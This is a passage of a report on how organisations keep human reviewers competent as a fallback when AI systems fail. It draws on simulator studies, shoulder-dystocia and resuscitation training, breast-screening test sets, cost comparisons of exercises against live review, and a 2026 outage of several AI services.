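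More expensive equipment made little measurable difference. The FAA also funded a trial in which Leland, Rogers and colleagues added a simulator mounted on a centrifuge, which can reproduce the forces a pilot feels in a steep recovery. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that pilots who trained in it lost less height than the desktop group in three of four upsets and recovered faster, but most of their advantage was not statistically significant. Leland worked for the centrifuge's manufacturer, so the authors had no obvious reason to understate its value.

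Any advantage from simulator practice may also disappear once people gain real experience. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Roessingh, who gave two groups desktop practice in aerobatics and a third group none. After all three had taken five hours of aerobatic lessons in an aircraft, the groups did not differ significantly. The desktop groups might have been ahead in the first lesson, and that early advantage could matter in a real upset, which pilots would face without five hours of lessons beforehand.

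### Simulator times and plant events

In the 1980s, researchers compared nuclear operators' simulator sessions with records of events at real plants. The NRC wanted to know how quickly operators act so it could decide which safety functions they could handle and which needed automation. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) reports that an early review found very few response times from real emergencies. The researchers therefore planned to collect most of their data in simulators and use the plant records to correct it.

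*Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) measured how long operators took, after the first sign of trouble, to make their first correct manual response. Experienced operators generally responded faster in the simulator than operators did in real events, and their times varied less. The operators in the simulator did not know which faults to expect, but they knew they were in an exercise. Plant records also combine events from different plants and conditions, which would make the times vary more even if the operators were equally skilled.

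This comparison cannot measure transfer, because it included no operators without simulator training. It does show that a plant would be unwise to assume its crews will be as fast in a real event as in a drill. If a crew has ten minutes to act and takes nine in the simulator, it may have no margin in a real event.

Simulator data are least reliable for the most severe accidents. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* includes some scenarios selected because they happened often enough at real plants to allow a comparison, which rules out the most severe accidents. A draft industry standard assumed that operators would need more time in rare, severe events to get over the shock, but in the paper's boiling-water reactor sessions, response times were not systematically related to severity. The simulator data cannot show whether severity does not slow operators down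 or whether a simulated accident does not shock them.

The programme's final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions* by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, combined the simulator times, plant records and analyses of each task in a computer model that predicts how long a crew will take. A plant could apply the same idea more simply by comparing its crews' times in real, minor disturbances with their simulator times for the same disturbances, and allowing for the difference when it sets time limits.

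### Shoulder dystocia and newborn injuries

Medical researchers can sometimes see whether training helps real patients, because hospitals handle enough emergencies to count the results. One such emergency is shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have to free the shoulder quickly without damaging the nerves from the baby's neck to the arm. Shoulder dystocia happens in 2 to 3 percent of births, according to *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury*, and known risk factors predict it poorly, so every maternity team has to be ready for it.

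The best-known result comes from a hospital in Bristol, UK, that made simulation training in shoulder dystocia compulsory for all maternity staff. The review *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* reports that Draycott and colleagues compared births with shoulder dystocia before and after the training. The share of babies with a nerve injury fell from 9.3 percent to 2.3 percent, a relative reduction with a 95 percent confidence interval of 43 to 89 percent. Staff also used the recommended manoeuvres more often, which makes it more plausible that the training caused the improvement. In another study cited by the review, staff still managed shoulder dystocia better more than 12 months after training.

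But the study compared two periods, and the hospital may have changed in other ways between them. Training may also lead staff to record milder cases as shoulder dystocia, which would lower the injury rate without preventing any injuries. That seems unlikely in Bristol, where staff recorded shoulder dystocia in about 2 percent of births in both periods.

*Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) reports that shoulder dystocia with injury fell from 0.45 percent to 0.18 percent of all deliveries after a hospital in Galveston, Texas, introduced reading, videos, classes and drills. This result is harder to interpret because the hospital started the programme after injuries rose in 2023, and the rate would probably have fallen somewhat after an unusually bad year even without training. The change was also not statistically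 significant (p = 0.097). A hospital would need about 6,800 deliveries in each period to detect a drop of that size reliably.

Randomised trials have found less benefit. In 2017 Fransen and colleagues reported a trial in 24 Dutch maternity units, half of which sent their teams to a simulation centre for one day. Over the next year, trained and untrained units had the same overall rate of serious complications. Injuries from shoulder dystocia were about half as common in the trained units, but this was one of several outcomes, and the confidence interval extended almost to no effect. In 2020 Lenguerrand and colleagues reported a trial that introduced PROMPT, a training programme developed in Bristol, at 12 Scottish maternity units in random order. The programme did not reduce the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. The researchers found it harder than expected to get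 units to run the training themselves, so the result may reflect the difficulty of introducing PROMPT on a large scale more than the effect of the training at its best.

The Dutch trial is better evidence than the Bristol figures on whether training helps in general, because it assigned units to training at random. The two are compatible if one day of training reduces injuries in shoulder dystocia but has little effect on other emergencies. Compulsory local training for all staff might achieve more, but the Scottish trial gives little reason to expect that everywhere.

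### Hospital resuscitation drills

Hospitals also run mock codes, drills in which staff respond to a simulated cardiac arrest. In 2011 Andreatta and colleagues reported on a children's hospital that called mock codes at random times and increased their number over four years. Survival after real cardiac arrests rose to about 50 percent and was strongly correlated with the number of drills (a correlation of 0.87). But two things that both increase over four years will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other, and the hospital's care may have improved in many ways.

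In 2018 Josey and colleagues compared hospitals that ran mock codes more and less actively. About 43 percent of patients survived a cardiac arrest in the more active hospitals, against about 32 percent in the others. The drills probably do not explain the whole gap, because hospitals with the staff and commitment to run many drills may also treat patients better, and some may have healthier patients.

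In 2008, Wayne and colleagues reported that in real cardiac arrests at a Chicago hospital, teams led by simulator-trained doctors took 68 percent of the steps that guidelines recommend, compared with 44 percent for teams whose leaders had trained in the traditional way. This is better evidence that practised skill carries over than survival rates alone would be, because the researchers recorded what the teams did. However, they did not assign doctors to the two kinds of training at random, and the study was too small to settle whether the difference saved lives.

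### Why the results differ

The medical findings look stronger than those from aviation partly because the emergencies are more common. A maternity unit with 5,000 births a year can expect 100 to 150 cases of shoulder dystocia. An airline might never have a serious upset, so researchers have to stage one, usually for a few dozen pilots. Maternity staff also get some real practice between drills, unlike a nuclear crew that has never faced a real accident, so the benefit researchers see in maternity units may depend on both the drills and the real cases.

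Drills in a fixed sequence are also more likely to carry over than drills in judgement, unless the simulator is accurate and the practice varied. For shoulder dystocia, staff call for help and work through a short list of manoeuvres until one frees the baby. People can learn this sequence, or a similar one for resuscitation, on a mannequin because the steps are the same in a real emergency. A pilot in an upset has to judge the size and timing of each movement from the aircraft's attitude and speed.

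In Bristol, all the staff who might attend a birth trained together in their own hospital. Mock codes go further, since the actual team has to reach the ward and find the equipment there. Such a drill can reveal a locked cupboard or a missing drug, and fixing it will help patients even if nobody's skill improves. A hospital may care only about the total benefit, but an organisation that wants to preserve individual skill should not count the benefit of such fixes as transfer. The Learjet study tested single pilots, who had no such help.

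Most of the impressive results also come from programmes that introduced training along with other changes, which makes the effect of the training hard to isolate. Galveston combined four kinds of teaching, and the children's hospital changed its drills over several years. Surveys that link recovery testing to better software operations have the same problem. Trials that assigned training at random, or at least compared trained and untrained groups over the same period, have found smaller and less consistent benefits.

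### A trial that would answer the question

None of these studies tested whether exercises maintain a skill once an automated system has taken over the work. An organisation could test this by adapting the experiment suggested for airline pilots and randomly assigning qualified staff to keep doing part of the live work by hand, to practise only in exercises, or to do neither. After several months, all three groups would take an unannounced test at their normal workplace with the automation switched off. Without the group that does neither, equal scores in the other two could mean either that exercises work or that the skill would not have faded anyway.

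Gan and Gan propose a related design that separates the effect of the automation from that of the training. A company would give an automated checker to its teams in random order, so that during the rollout some teams had it and others did not. A separate random draw would decide which teams got extra training. Researchers would test everyone without the checker, before the rollout and repeatedly afterwards, and record how much each team practised. Gan and Gan would judge the extra training by the test results rather than by the hours spent on it.

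A test of whether practised skill carries over has to resemble a real failure more than it resembles the exercises. If it used the same simulator, the exercise group would have an advantage that might disappear at work. Staff should not know the date, since people perform worse when a problem surprises them. Researchers should score the first attempt, before anyone can relearn, and count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

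Suppose that after a year the live practice group catches 80 percent of errors, the exercise group 74 percent and the group without practice 60 percent. Exercises would have preserved 70 percent of the benefit of live practice, or 14 of the 20 points. If individual scores typically vary by about 10 points, ten people in each group would usually be enough to show that exercises beat no practice. Reliably detecting the 6-point gap between exercises and live practice would take about 45 people in each group, and more if the researchers assigned whole teams rather than individuals. A small trial that finds no difference between the two would therefore not show that they are equally good.

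Cross notes that some tasks are too dangerous to test on the real equipment, such as landing a helicopter after both engines fail. Researchers could still run the full trial on less dangerous tasks that need the same skills, such as a hand-flown approach for airline pilots. For the rest, they would have to compare people's responses in real incidents with their recent practice, as the nuclear researchers tried to do with plant records. They would need to collect these records from many companies to get enough cases.

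## What exercises cost compared with live review

Exercises may be the better choice even if they preserve less skill than live practice, because they usually cost much less. An organisation that runs exercises pays for equipment, for people to write scenarios and check the answers, and for the hours staff spend practising. Exercises can also do accidental harm, such as the outages that Google's recovery tests have caused. Live review requires paid labour on every case, delays cases, and can add reviewers' errors.

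Delays in live review can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes six minutes over each on average, with some taking much longer. In the simplest standard model of a queue, a case waits an average of 24 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, and almost two hours if the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time. To keep waits short, the organisation has to employ more reviewers than the workload needs, and paying for their idle time is part of the cost of live review.

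### Flight simulators

Equipment for realistic exercises can be very expensive. Emirates invested about $48 million in three full-flight simulators, a simulator without motion, and two devices for training cabin crew, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Emirates crew trained to be future fit and A350-ready*. Each full-flight simulator therefore cost at most about $16 million. Emirates later invested 500 million dirhams (about $136 million) in a training centre with six simulator bays, according to the Dubai Media Office's *The new Emirates Crew Training Centre powers next-gen aviation growth*. Spring Airlines, a Chinese carrier, put 800 million yuan ($111 million) into its own training base in 2014, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Spring Airlines receives first domestically-made A320 flight simulator* (2025). Simpler devices cost far less, and Frasca (2021), a manufacturer,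 gave a range from several thousand dollars to several million.

The cost of a simulator hour depends mainly on how many hours the owner can fill. A $16 million simulator that lasts 20 years costs $800,000 a year before interest, maintenance, the building and the instructors. An airline with 500 pilots, each flying two four-hour sessions a year in pairs, would use it for 2,000 hours a year, at $400 an hour. A training company that filled 6,000 hours would pay $133 an hour. This is why airlines often share simulators. Airbus's new campus in Toulouse runs day and night and takes about 9,000 trainees a year (Airbus, *Training the next generation of pilots, technicians and cabin crew*, 2026).

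Even specialist companies can have trouble filling their simulators. CAE, a Canadian company that builds simulators and sells training on them, had 373 full-flight simulators in its network in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year. It reported a utilisation rate of 71 percent, down from 76 percent a year earlier. At the end of the 2026 financial year, CAE announced a plan to remove 10 percent of its commercial full-flight simulators and relocate or reorganise more than a dozen others.

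Owners also have to prove that a simulator still behaves like the aircraft. The FAA oversaw 190 simulators in 1990 and 1,181 at the end of 2025, according to *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The FAA's first evaluation of a simulator typically takes a team three days on site. Later evaluations take about a day and happen every one to three years. A simulator automatically loses its approval if its owner moves it to another location, even a nearby one, and it then needs a new evaluation unless the FAA decides otherwise.

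The FAA's simulator programme has 25 staff, only two more than in 1990, so it now evaluates simulators with good records less often. One owner told GAO that it had responded by inspecting its own simulators more often, which moves part of the work from the regulator to the owner. Another asked the FAA for more frequent evaluations, but the FAA will not consider such requests. An organisation that builds its own exercises will likewise have to check them whenever the live system changes.

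Despite these costs, the FAA considers simulators more cost-effective than aircraft for training, because pilots can practise several scenarios in one session.

### Staff time in aviation and nuclear power

A US captain who takes two four-hour simulator sessions and 24 hours of classroom training a year trains for 32 hours. The 747 pilots Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so this would be about one hour of training for every 20 hours of flying.

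Nuclear plants that train their crews regularly have to employ more operators than the shifts alone require. Someone has to be in the control room for all 168 hours of the week. As an illustration, four crews could just cover that at 42 hours each, with no time for leave or training. If a plant employed six crews and sent each to training one week in six, about 17 percent of their working time would go to training.

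A nuclear company also spreads the cost of a simulator over fewer people. Pilots from many airlines can train on the same A320 simulator, but a plant-referenced simulator models one plant, so few crews from other plants have a use for it.

Live practice costs airlines and nuclear plants very little. The law requires pilots in the cockpit and operators in the control room whatever the automation can do, so their employers pay for those hours anyway. A company that uses AI to decide loan applications might not need anyone to read them. If it has staff read them to stay in practice, their wages are a cost of practice.

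### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a company has 20 reviewers, whose time costs $60 an hour, and an AI system that will be out of service for five days in the coming year. On each of those days the cases contain 30 errors that the reviewers could catch. The company can keep each reviewer on live cases for 1,600 hours, or assign them to other work and give them 40 hours of exercises.

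| | Live review | Exercises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours per reviewer | 1,600 | 40 |
| Reviewers' time | $1,920,000 | $48,000 |
| Writing scenarios | None | $150,000 |
| Total cost | $1,920,000 | $198,000 |
| Share of errors caught in the outage | 75 percent | 65 percent |
| Errors caught, out of 150 | 112.5 | 97.5 |

Live review costs $1,722,000 more and catches 15 more errors during the outage, so it is worth the extra money only if a missed error costs more than $114,800. A wrong decision on a small loan would cost far less than that, but a missed cancer might cost more.

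Most of the exercise budget goes on scenarios. If reviewers handle ten cases an hour and all work through the same 400, the company spends $375 on each case, or about six hours of an expert's time at $60 an hour. The total cost of the scenarios doesn't rise with the number of reviewers, so if a team of 200 used the same cases, the cost of exercises would fall from $9,900 to $3,150 per person.

The $114,800 threshold depends heavily on assumptions that a company would find hard to check. If exercised staff caught 70 percent of errors instead of 65, the gap would shrink to 7.5 errors and the threshold would double to $229,600. A company with 20 reviewers could not reliably measure a difference of five or ten points by testing its own staff. A 50-day outage at the original detection rates would lower the threshold to $11,480, but staff would be working by hand throughout, so the exercised group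 would probably catch up.

The company could also provide no practice. Suppose its reviewers would then catch 45 percent of the errors. Exercises would catch 30 more errors for $198,000, or $6,600 for each extra error. With these numbers, a company should provide no practice if a missed error costs less than $6,600, use exercises if it costs between $6,600 and $114,800, and pay for live review only if it costs more.

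Full-time live review is an expensive way to keep people in practice, and a company could use much less of it. Nuclear operators must work at least 56 hours a quarter on shift, or 224 hours a year. If the 20 reviewers decided live cases for that long, it would cost $268,800, about a seventh of the cost of full-time review. If this were enough to keep them at 75 percent, live practice would be better value than exercises once a missed error cost more than $4,720. Nobody knows whether 224 hours would be enough, but because part-time review costs so much less, a company should compare exercises with the smallest amount of live work that keeps people competent.

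### Reviewers with no other useful work

The comparison assumes that reviewers do other work worth $60 an hour when they are not reviewing. If the company has no other work for them but keeps paying them so that they are available in an outage, their wages count on both sides. Live review then costs $1,920,000, and exercises cost $2,070,000, which is the same wages plus $150,000 for scenarios. Live review would also catch more errors, so exercises would have no advantage in this comparison.

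Most companies will be somewhere in between. An underwriter moved off routine applications might spend the time on work worth less than their wage. Live review takes 1,560 more hours from each of 20 people but saves the $150,000 cost of the scenarios. If each hour away from live review is worth v dollars, live review costs an extra 31,200v − 150,000 dollars. Dividing that by the 15 extra errors it catches gives the threshold in dollars per error.

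| Value of an hour spent on other work | Live review pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---:|---:|
| $60 | $114,800 |
| $30 | $52,400 |
| $15 | $21,200 |
| $4.81 or less | Any amount |

A company should therefore work out what its reviewers would otherwise do before it compares the cost of exercises with that of live review. In the first months after an AI system arrives, reviewers may have little else to do, and live review costs almost nothing extra. It becomes expensive once the company has found them other work or stopped replacing those who leave.

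### Errors on ordinary days

So far the example has counted only errors made during the outage, but live reviewers also change decisions during the rest of the year. At ten cases an hour, the 20 reviewers would handle 320,000 cases a year. If they removed one more error than they added in every thousand cases, they would prevent 320 errors, compared with the 15 they save in the outage. Live review would then be worth its cost if an error cost more than about $5,140.

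If reviewers added one more error than they removed in every thousand cases, live review would cause 320 errors to prevent 15. It would then be worse than exercises on accuracy alone, without counting wages. This could easily happen where the AI is better than the reviewers, since the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that in such cases people and AI together did worse on average than the AI alone.

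A very small effect on ordinary cases can therefore outweigh the whole difference in readiness for an outage. A company can measure that effect fairly cheaply by having experts judge a random sample of the cases in which a reviewer overruled the AI. If reviewers are usually right when they overrule it, better decisions alone may justify the cost of live review, and the practice is an added benefit. If they are usually wrong, the company should stop letting them change decisions. It can instead give them exercises or have them record their own decisions on live cases without affecting the outcome. These shadow decisions avoid the added errors and most of the delay, but not the cost of labour.

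### Why a company may drop practice when its checker improves

A company could make these calculations correctly and still end up with staff who cannot cope in an outage. This happens in Gan and Gan's model because an organisation with a better automated checker invests less in its staff's skill. It can have staff practise on routine work or pay for separate training. A small amount of training costs much less than practice for the same gain in skill, but each further unit of training costs more than the last.

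| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of training per period | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest | 100 percent | 0.27 | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent |
| Middle | 31 percent | 0.21 | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent |
| Strongest | 0 percent | 0.07 | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent |

In Gan and Gan's model, as the checker improves, the organisation first cuts the most expensive separate training, then the practice on routine work, and keeps only the cheapest separate training. This result follows from the costs they assumed. If good exercises were very expensive to write, the organisation might keep some live practice instead.

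Over a long simulated history in which the checker is down a fifth of the time, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. An organisation that judges itself by its average will be satisfied with that result, but patients or borrowers whose cases come up during an interruption may not be.

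Gan and Gan calculate the cost of a minimum standard that requires an organisation to always hold enough skill to catch at least half the errors during any interruption. The organisations with the two weaker checkers already meet this standard. For the one with the strongest checker, it raises the total cost of errors and skill maintenance by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. That is still a third less than the 1.203 for the organisation with the middle checker, so on these figures a company could buy the better checker, pay to keep its staff competent, and still have lower total costs.

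Organisations have a further reason to spend too little when other people suffer from their errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears all the harm catches 50 percent of errors when the checker first fails, but one that bears 30 percent of the harm catches only 23 percent. An organisation that bears less than about 3.4 percent invests in no skill. A hospital that pays compensation for only a few of its missed diagnoses could spend too little on either live review or exercises, because it pays for them while patients get most of the benefit.

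The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. In software, a major change can disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time, so staff may have the most errors to find when they are least prepared.

### Staff who can leave

Staff can also take their skills to another employer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI usually does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. The firm chooses each worker's engagement, which is how much of the work it gives that worker instead of the AI. More engagement lowers output today but builds the skill the firm will need when the AI fails.

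Suppose the AI completes 90 percent of tasks correctly when it works, a worker alone completes 60 percent, and the success rate with a fully engaged worker is the average of the two. Full engagement would then lower the success rate to 75 percent, and engagement in a fifth of the work would lower it to 87 percent.

The model also implies that a worker's skill stays constant when the worker is engaged in a share γ/(φπ + γ) of the work. Here γ is the rate at which skill fades when the AI does the work, φ is the rate at which an engaged worker learns, and π is the probability that the AI fails. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.3 and φ to 0.5. With those values, the firm must engage workers in 86 percent of the work to preserve their skill if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and in 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. The share rises because workers get less practice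 at handling failures when the AI is more reliable.

This result assumes that workers learn only on the job, both by working with the AI and by taking over when it fails. Exercises would make learning depend less on how often the AI fails in live work, because a trainer can stage as many failures as the trainees need. Under this model, the most reliable systems therefore look like the best candidates for separate practice, but the model does not include exercises, so it cannot show how well they would work.

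When workers cannot leave, the firm in the model invests most in its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve. It invests less when it expects the AI to become more reliable. How well the AI performs when it works does not affect this investment, because the firm needs the workers' skill only when the AI is not working.

When workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages, a firm can attract them by offering work that builds their skill. This gives it a reason to invest in its more skilled workers, who gain the most in future wages. A more capable AI increases that investment. A more reliable AI can either raise or lower engagement. In one illustration, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Few firms would rely on such a system, so for most real deployments the prediction is that better reliability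 reduces engagement.

Worker mobility can also discourage firms from investing in training. If workers pay little attention to how much a job will teach them, each firm invests no more than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and usually less, because a rival may get the benefit. In one numerical example with two identical firms, only one trains its workers, and it earns 7.465 per worker while the other earns 7.732. The example doesn't establish that this outcome is common, since its AI fails 72 percent of the time in the first period and 48 percent in the second.

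Both papers are theoretical and don't test their predictions with field data. Singh and colleagues prove their results under stated assumptions and illustrate them with numbers they chose. The models show why a well-run firm might let fallback skill decline, but not how many firms do so or how much skill they lose. Researchers could begin to find out by comparing similar firms before and after a large improvement in their AI tools, recording how much they spend on practice, how many skilled staff leave, and how well the remaining staff work without the tools.

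The risk of losing trained staff is probably greater when practice improves general judgement than when it teaches one employer's systems. Reviewers who get better at judging loans are worth more to any bank, while few other employers will pay for experience in rehearsing one bank's recovery procedure. Economists since Gary Becker, whose 1962 analysis Singh and colleagues cite, have expected employers to share the cost of training that is useful only to them, but not of training that workers can use anywhere. A company may therefore pay for drills on its own systems but neglect the general judgement its reviewers would need in an unfamiliar case. Aviation and nuclear regulators reduce this problem by requiring every employer to train its staff, so that no airline or power company can save money by leaving all the training to its competitors.

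## Exercises for people who review AI decisions

People who review scans, insurance claims, code or flagged posts work at ordinary screens, so their usual software can serve as the simulator. Their employer takes past cases whose correct answers it knows, removes the AI's score or recommendation, and has reviewers decide them. Working through these archived cases uses the same equipment as the real job and much of the same thinking. An airline pays millions for a cockpit simulator of comparable realism, while most of the cost here goes on choosing cases and checking the answers.

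Working conditions are harder to copy in an exercise. Reviewers know they are taking a test, errors turn up far more often than in daily work, and no queue builds up while they think.

### Finding cases with known answers

Breast screening exercises can use cases with reliable answers. A biopsy confirms each cancer, and a clear mammogram three years later confirms that a woman had none. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have. There may be no later event that shows whether a flagged post broke the rules, so moderation exercises use the answer that a panel of experienced moderators agreed on.

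Where natural errors are too rare, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified work. A software company could put a faulty permission check into an otherwise correct code change and see which reviewers notice. This measures how well people find the kinds of error the organisers thought to plant. Organisers should also avoid basing the exercise's correct answers on decisions that staff made with the AI's help, because the exercise would then teach reviewers to repeat the AI's mistakes.

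Old cases also become less like current ones as fraudsters change their methods and a lender's applicants change with the economy. Replacing the cases every year solves this but makes it hard to tell whether a lower score means weaker reviewers or harder cases. An organisation could keep some cases secret and reuse them each year as a fixed comparison, until people began to remember them.

### Tests for breast-screening readers

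The longest experience with archived cases comes from PERFORMS, which began in the UK in 1991. According to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023), all the country's breast-screening readers have to take part. Two sets of 60 difficult cases come out each year. Readers judge them at their own workstations, then see the correct answers with comments from a panel of expert radiologists. The organisers follow up with anyone who scores far below the rest.

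Roughly a third of the cases in a set contain cancer. *Look how far we have come* reports that in live screening in wealthy countries, only about 8 to 15 women in every 1,000 have it. A reader might therefore have to read the mammograms of 1,300 to 2,500 women to see 20 cancers, the number in one set. The same review notes that it can take years to tell from live records whether a reader is performing well.

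Test scores are only loosely related to live results. Among 452 mammogram readers in England between 2013 and 2016, the correlation between test and live results was 0.18 for cancers found, 0.15 for the share of women recalled for further checks, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer. Chance in the live figures explains some of this weakness. A reader with the minimum workload for inclusion, 4,500 women's mammograms as first reader over the three years, would find about 35 cancers, give or take six by chance.

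The tests were better at picking out a weak group. The 56 readers with unusually low test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in live screening, compared with 7.9 for the other readers. An employer could reasonably use low scores to decide whose work to check more closely, but not to rank its reviewers.

It is less clear whether the tests improve live work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 readers in New South Wales who took a similar Australian test. Their median live detection rate was 55.2 cancers per 10,000 cases in the two years before their first test and 61.6 in the two years after the test year (p = 0.06). The study had no comparison group, and one of its authors was on the board of a company that sells medical imaging education. The team's earlier work compared test-takers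 with colleagues who had not taken part, and found improvement only among test-takers who also read at least 2,000 live cases a year. If that holds more widely, test sets may supplement live practice but be unable to replace it.

Of the 41 readers, 28 improved and 13 got worse. Those who improved had found fewer cancers to begin with, so some of the change in both directions is probably due to chance. They had also flagged more cases in the test, correctly and incorrectly. They caught a median of 92.5 percent of the cancers, against 85 percent for the others, but correctly cleared only 66.5 percent of the cases without cancer, against 83 percent. Measures of overall accuracy did not predict who would improve.

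Practice can deliberately shift this balance. In October 2021, because false alarms were rising, the PERFORMS organisers issued an optional practice set to help readers recognise features that need no follow-up. Chen and colleagues compared 317 readers' results in the regular test rounds before and after it and found a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. The two rounds used different cases, and there was no comparison group.

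### Fewer live cases during lockdown

The pandemic let researchers see what happens to test scores when live work falls. In *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues (2023) report that screening in England stopped for about three months in 2020. The number of women screened fell by 44 percent, from 2.12 million to 1.19 million, but the standardised tests continued. The table shows average scores for five years. Its last column gives the sensitivity index, d′, calculated roughly from the two averages. This is a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm.

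| Year | Cancers flagged | Breasts correctly cleared | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 92.2 percent | 86.0 percent | 2.5 |
| 2019 | 85.0 percent | 78.8 percent | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 94.9 percent | 78.9 percent | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 89.8 percent | 82.3 percent | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 92.1 percent | 86.2 percent | 2.5 |

Readers caught more cancers in 2020 than in any other year from 2015 to 2022, but they also raised many false alarms. Michalopoulou and colleagues suggest that having less live work made readers more inclined to recall cases. The d′ for 2020 is within the range of the other years, so the scores are no evidence that readers had become worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. But the test sets vary in difficulty, and the organisers had chosen the 2020 cases before the lockdown, so an unusual set could explain the whole pattern.

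The interruption was also short, and readers still did more than half their usual work. An AI system that took over most reading for several years would be a much more severe test. The colonoscopy study is closer to that situation but did not use a standard set of cases.

### Hiding test cases in live work

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. A practice set with many errors therefore overstates how well reviewers will do in routine work, where errors are rarer.

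Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the same effect on radiologists in 2013. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only these 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

Airports routinely use planted cases. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and then learns that it was false. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. Screeners get practice at unpredictable moments, on their own equipment and with a queue waiting. EU security rules let this count as their recurrent image training if the library has at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least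 a third of working hours on the equipment.

The main weakness is that screeners may learn to recognise the artificial pictures. A screener who has seen the same pasted image of a pistol many times could score well and still miss a real one packed at an odd angle.

A bank could hide old applications among new ones in the same way, and a hospital could hide old scans. If one case in 50 were planted, reviewers would spend about 2 percent of their time on planted cases. The software would have to withdraw each one before anyone paid a claim or wrote to a patient. Planted cases can include the AI's answer, right or wrong, so they also test whether people still check it. But they have to be mixed with live cases, so an organisation that has taken its reviewers off live work altogether can only hold separate sessions, where everyone knows it is an exercise.

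### When the AI service goes down

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Claude and Grok began having problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI followed at 10:43. All three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes.

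Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" affected. Nobody has confirmed that the three failures had a common cause.

Many companies plan to switch to another provider's model in an outage. On the morning of the ChatGPT outage, that would have worked for some of them, depending on which model they chose and when they switched. But International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that the coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several providers, also had problems and attributed them to failures of Grok and Claude. A company that relies on a second model should therefore also rehearse losing both.

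In an outage of a few hours, the backlog may matter more than individual skill. Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 1,000 claims an hour, and 20 staff can each decide ten an hour by hand. In an outage as long as Grok's, about 3,600 claims would arrive and the staff would decide about 720. Their most important decision would be which claims to take first and which could safely wait. Reviewing archived cases without a queue gives no practice in this, but the organisers could release old cases as fast as live ones arrive and let the backlog grow.

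Staff may also find their own replacement for the missing AI. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports that CultureAI, a security company, analysed a Microsoft 365 outage and found that one in 11 users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant switched to another AI tool. Of those, 40 percent used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. CultureAI has a commercial interest in the problem, but organisers could easily check for it in a drill. If reviewers quietly paste case files into a free chatbot during the exercise, it measures the chatbot's skill instead of theirs and exposes customers' data.

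Someone also has to decide when to trust the service again. According to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the university's log of the incident, staff saw signs of recovery in OpenAI's service at 1:04 p.m. but did not confirm it until 2:33. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Johnny Yu recommends checking an AI system's outputs after a recovery, because the same input can produce different results. Reviewers could do this by running 50 archived cases through the restored system and comparing its answers with the correct ones before giving it new work.

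### When the AI is confidently wrong

Reviewers also need exercises in which the AI is running but gives bad advice, because a wrong answer is harder to notice than an outage. Most of the students in the spacecraft simulator accepted a false diagnosis even after practising with an aid that missed faults.

TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* proposes an exercise for television engineers. A trainee has 40 minutes to deal with a failure, using a simulated event log, a diagram of the signal's path, part of the station's written procedure and a polished AI report. The report attributes the failure to the master clock that keeps the equipment synchronised. But in the log, the clocks are healthy and the first sign of trouble appears further along the signal's path.

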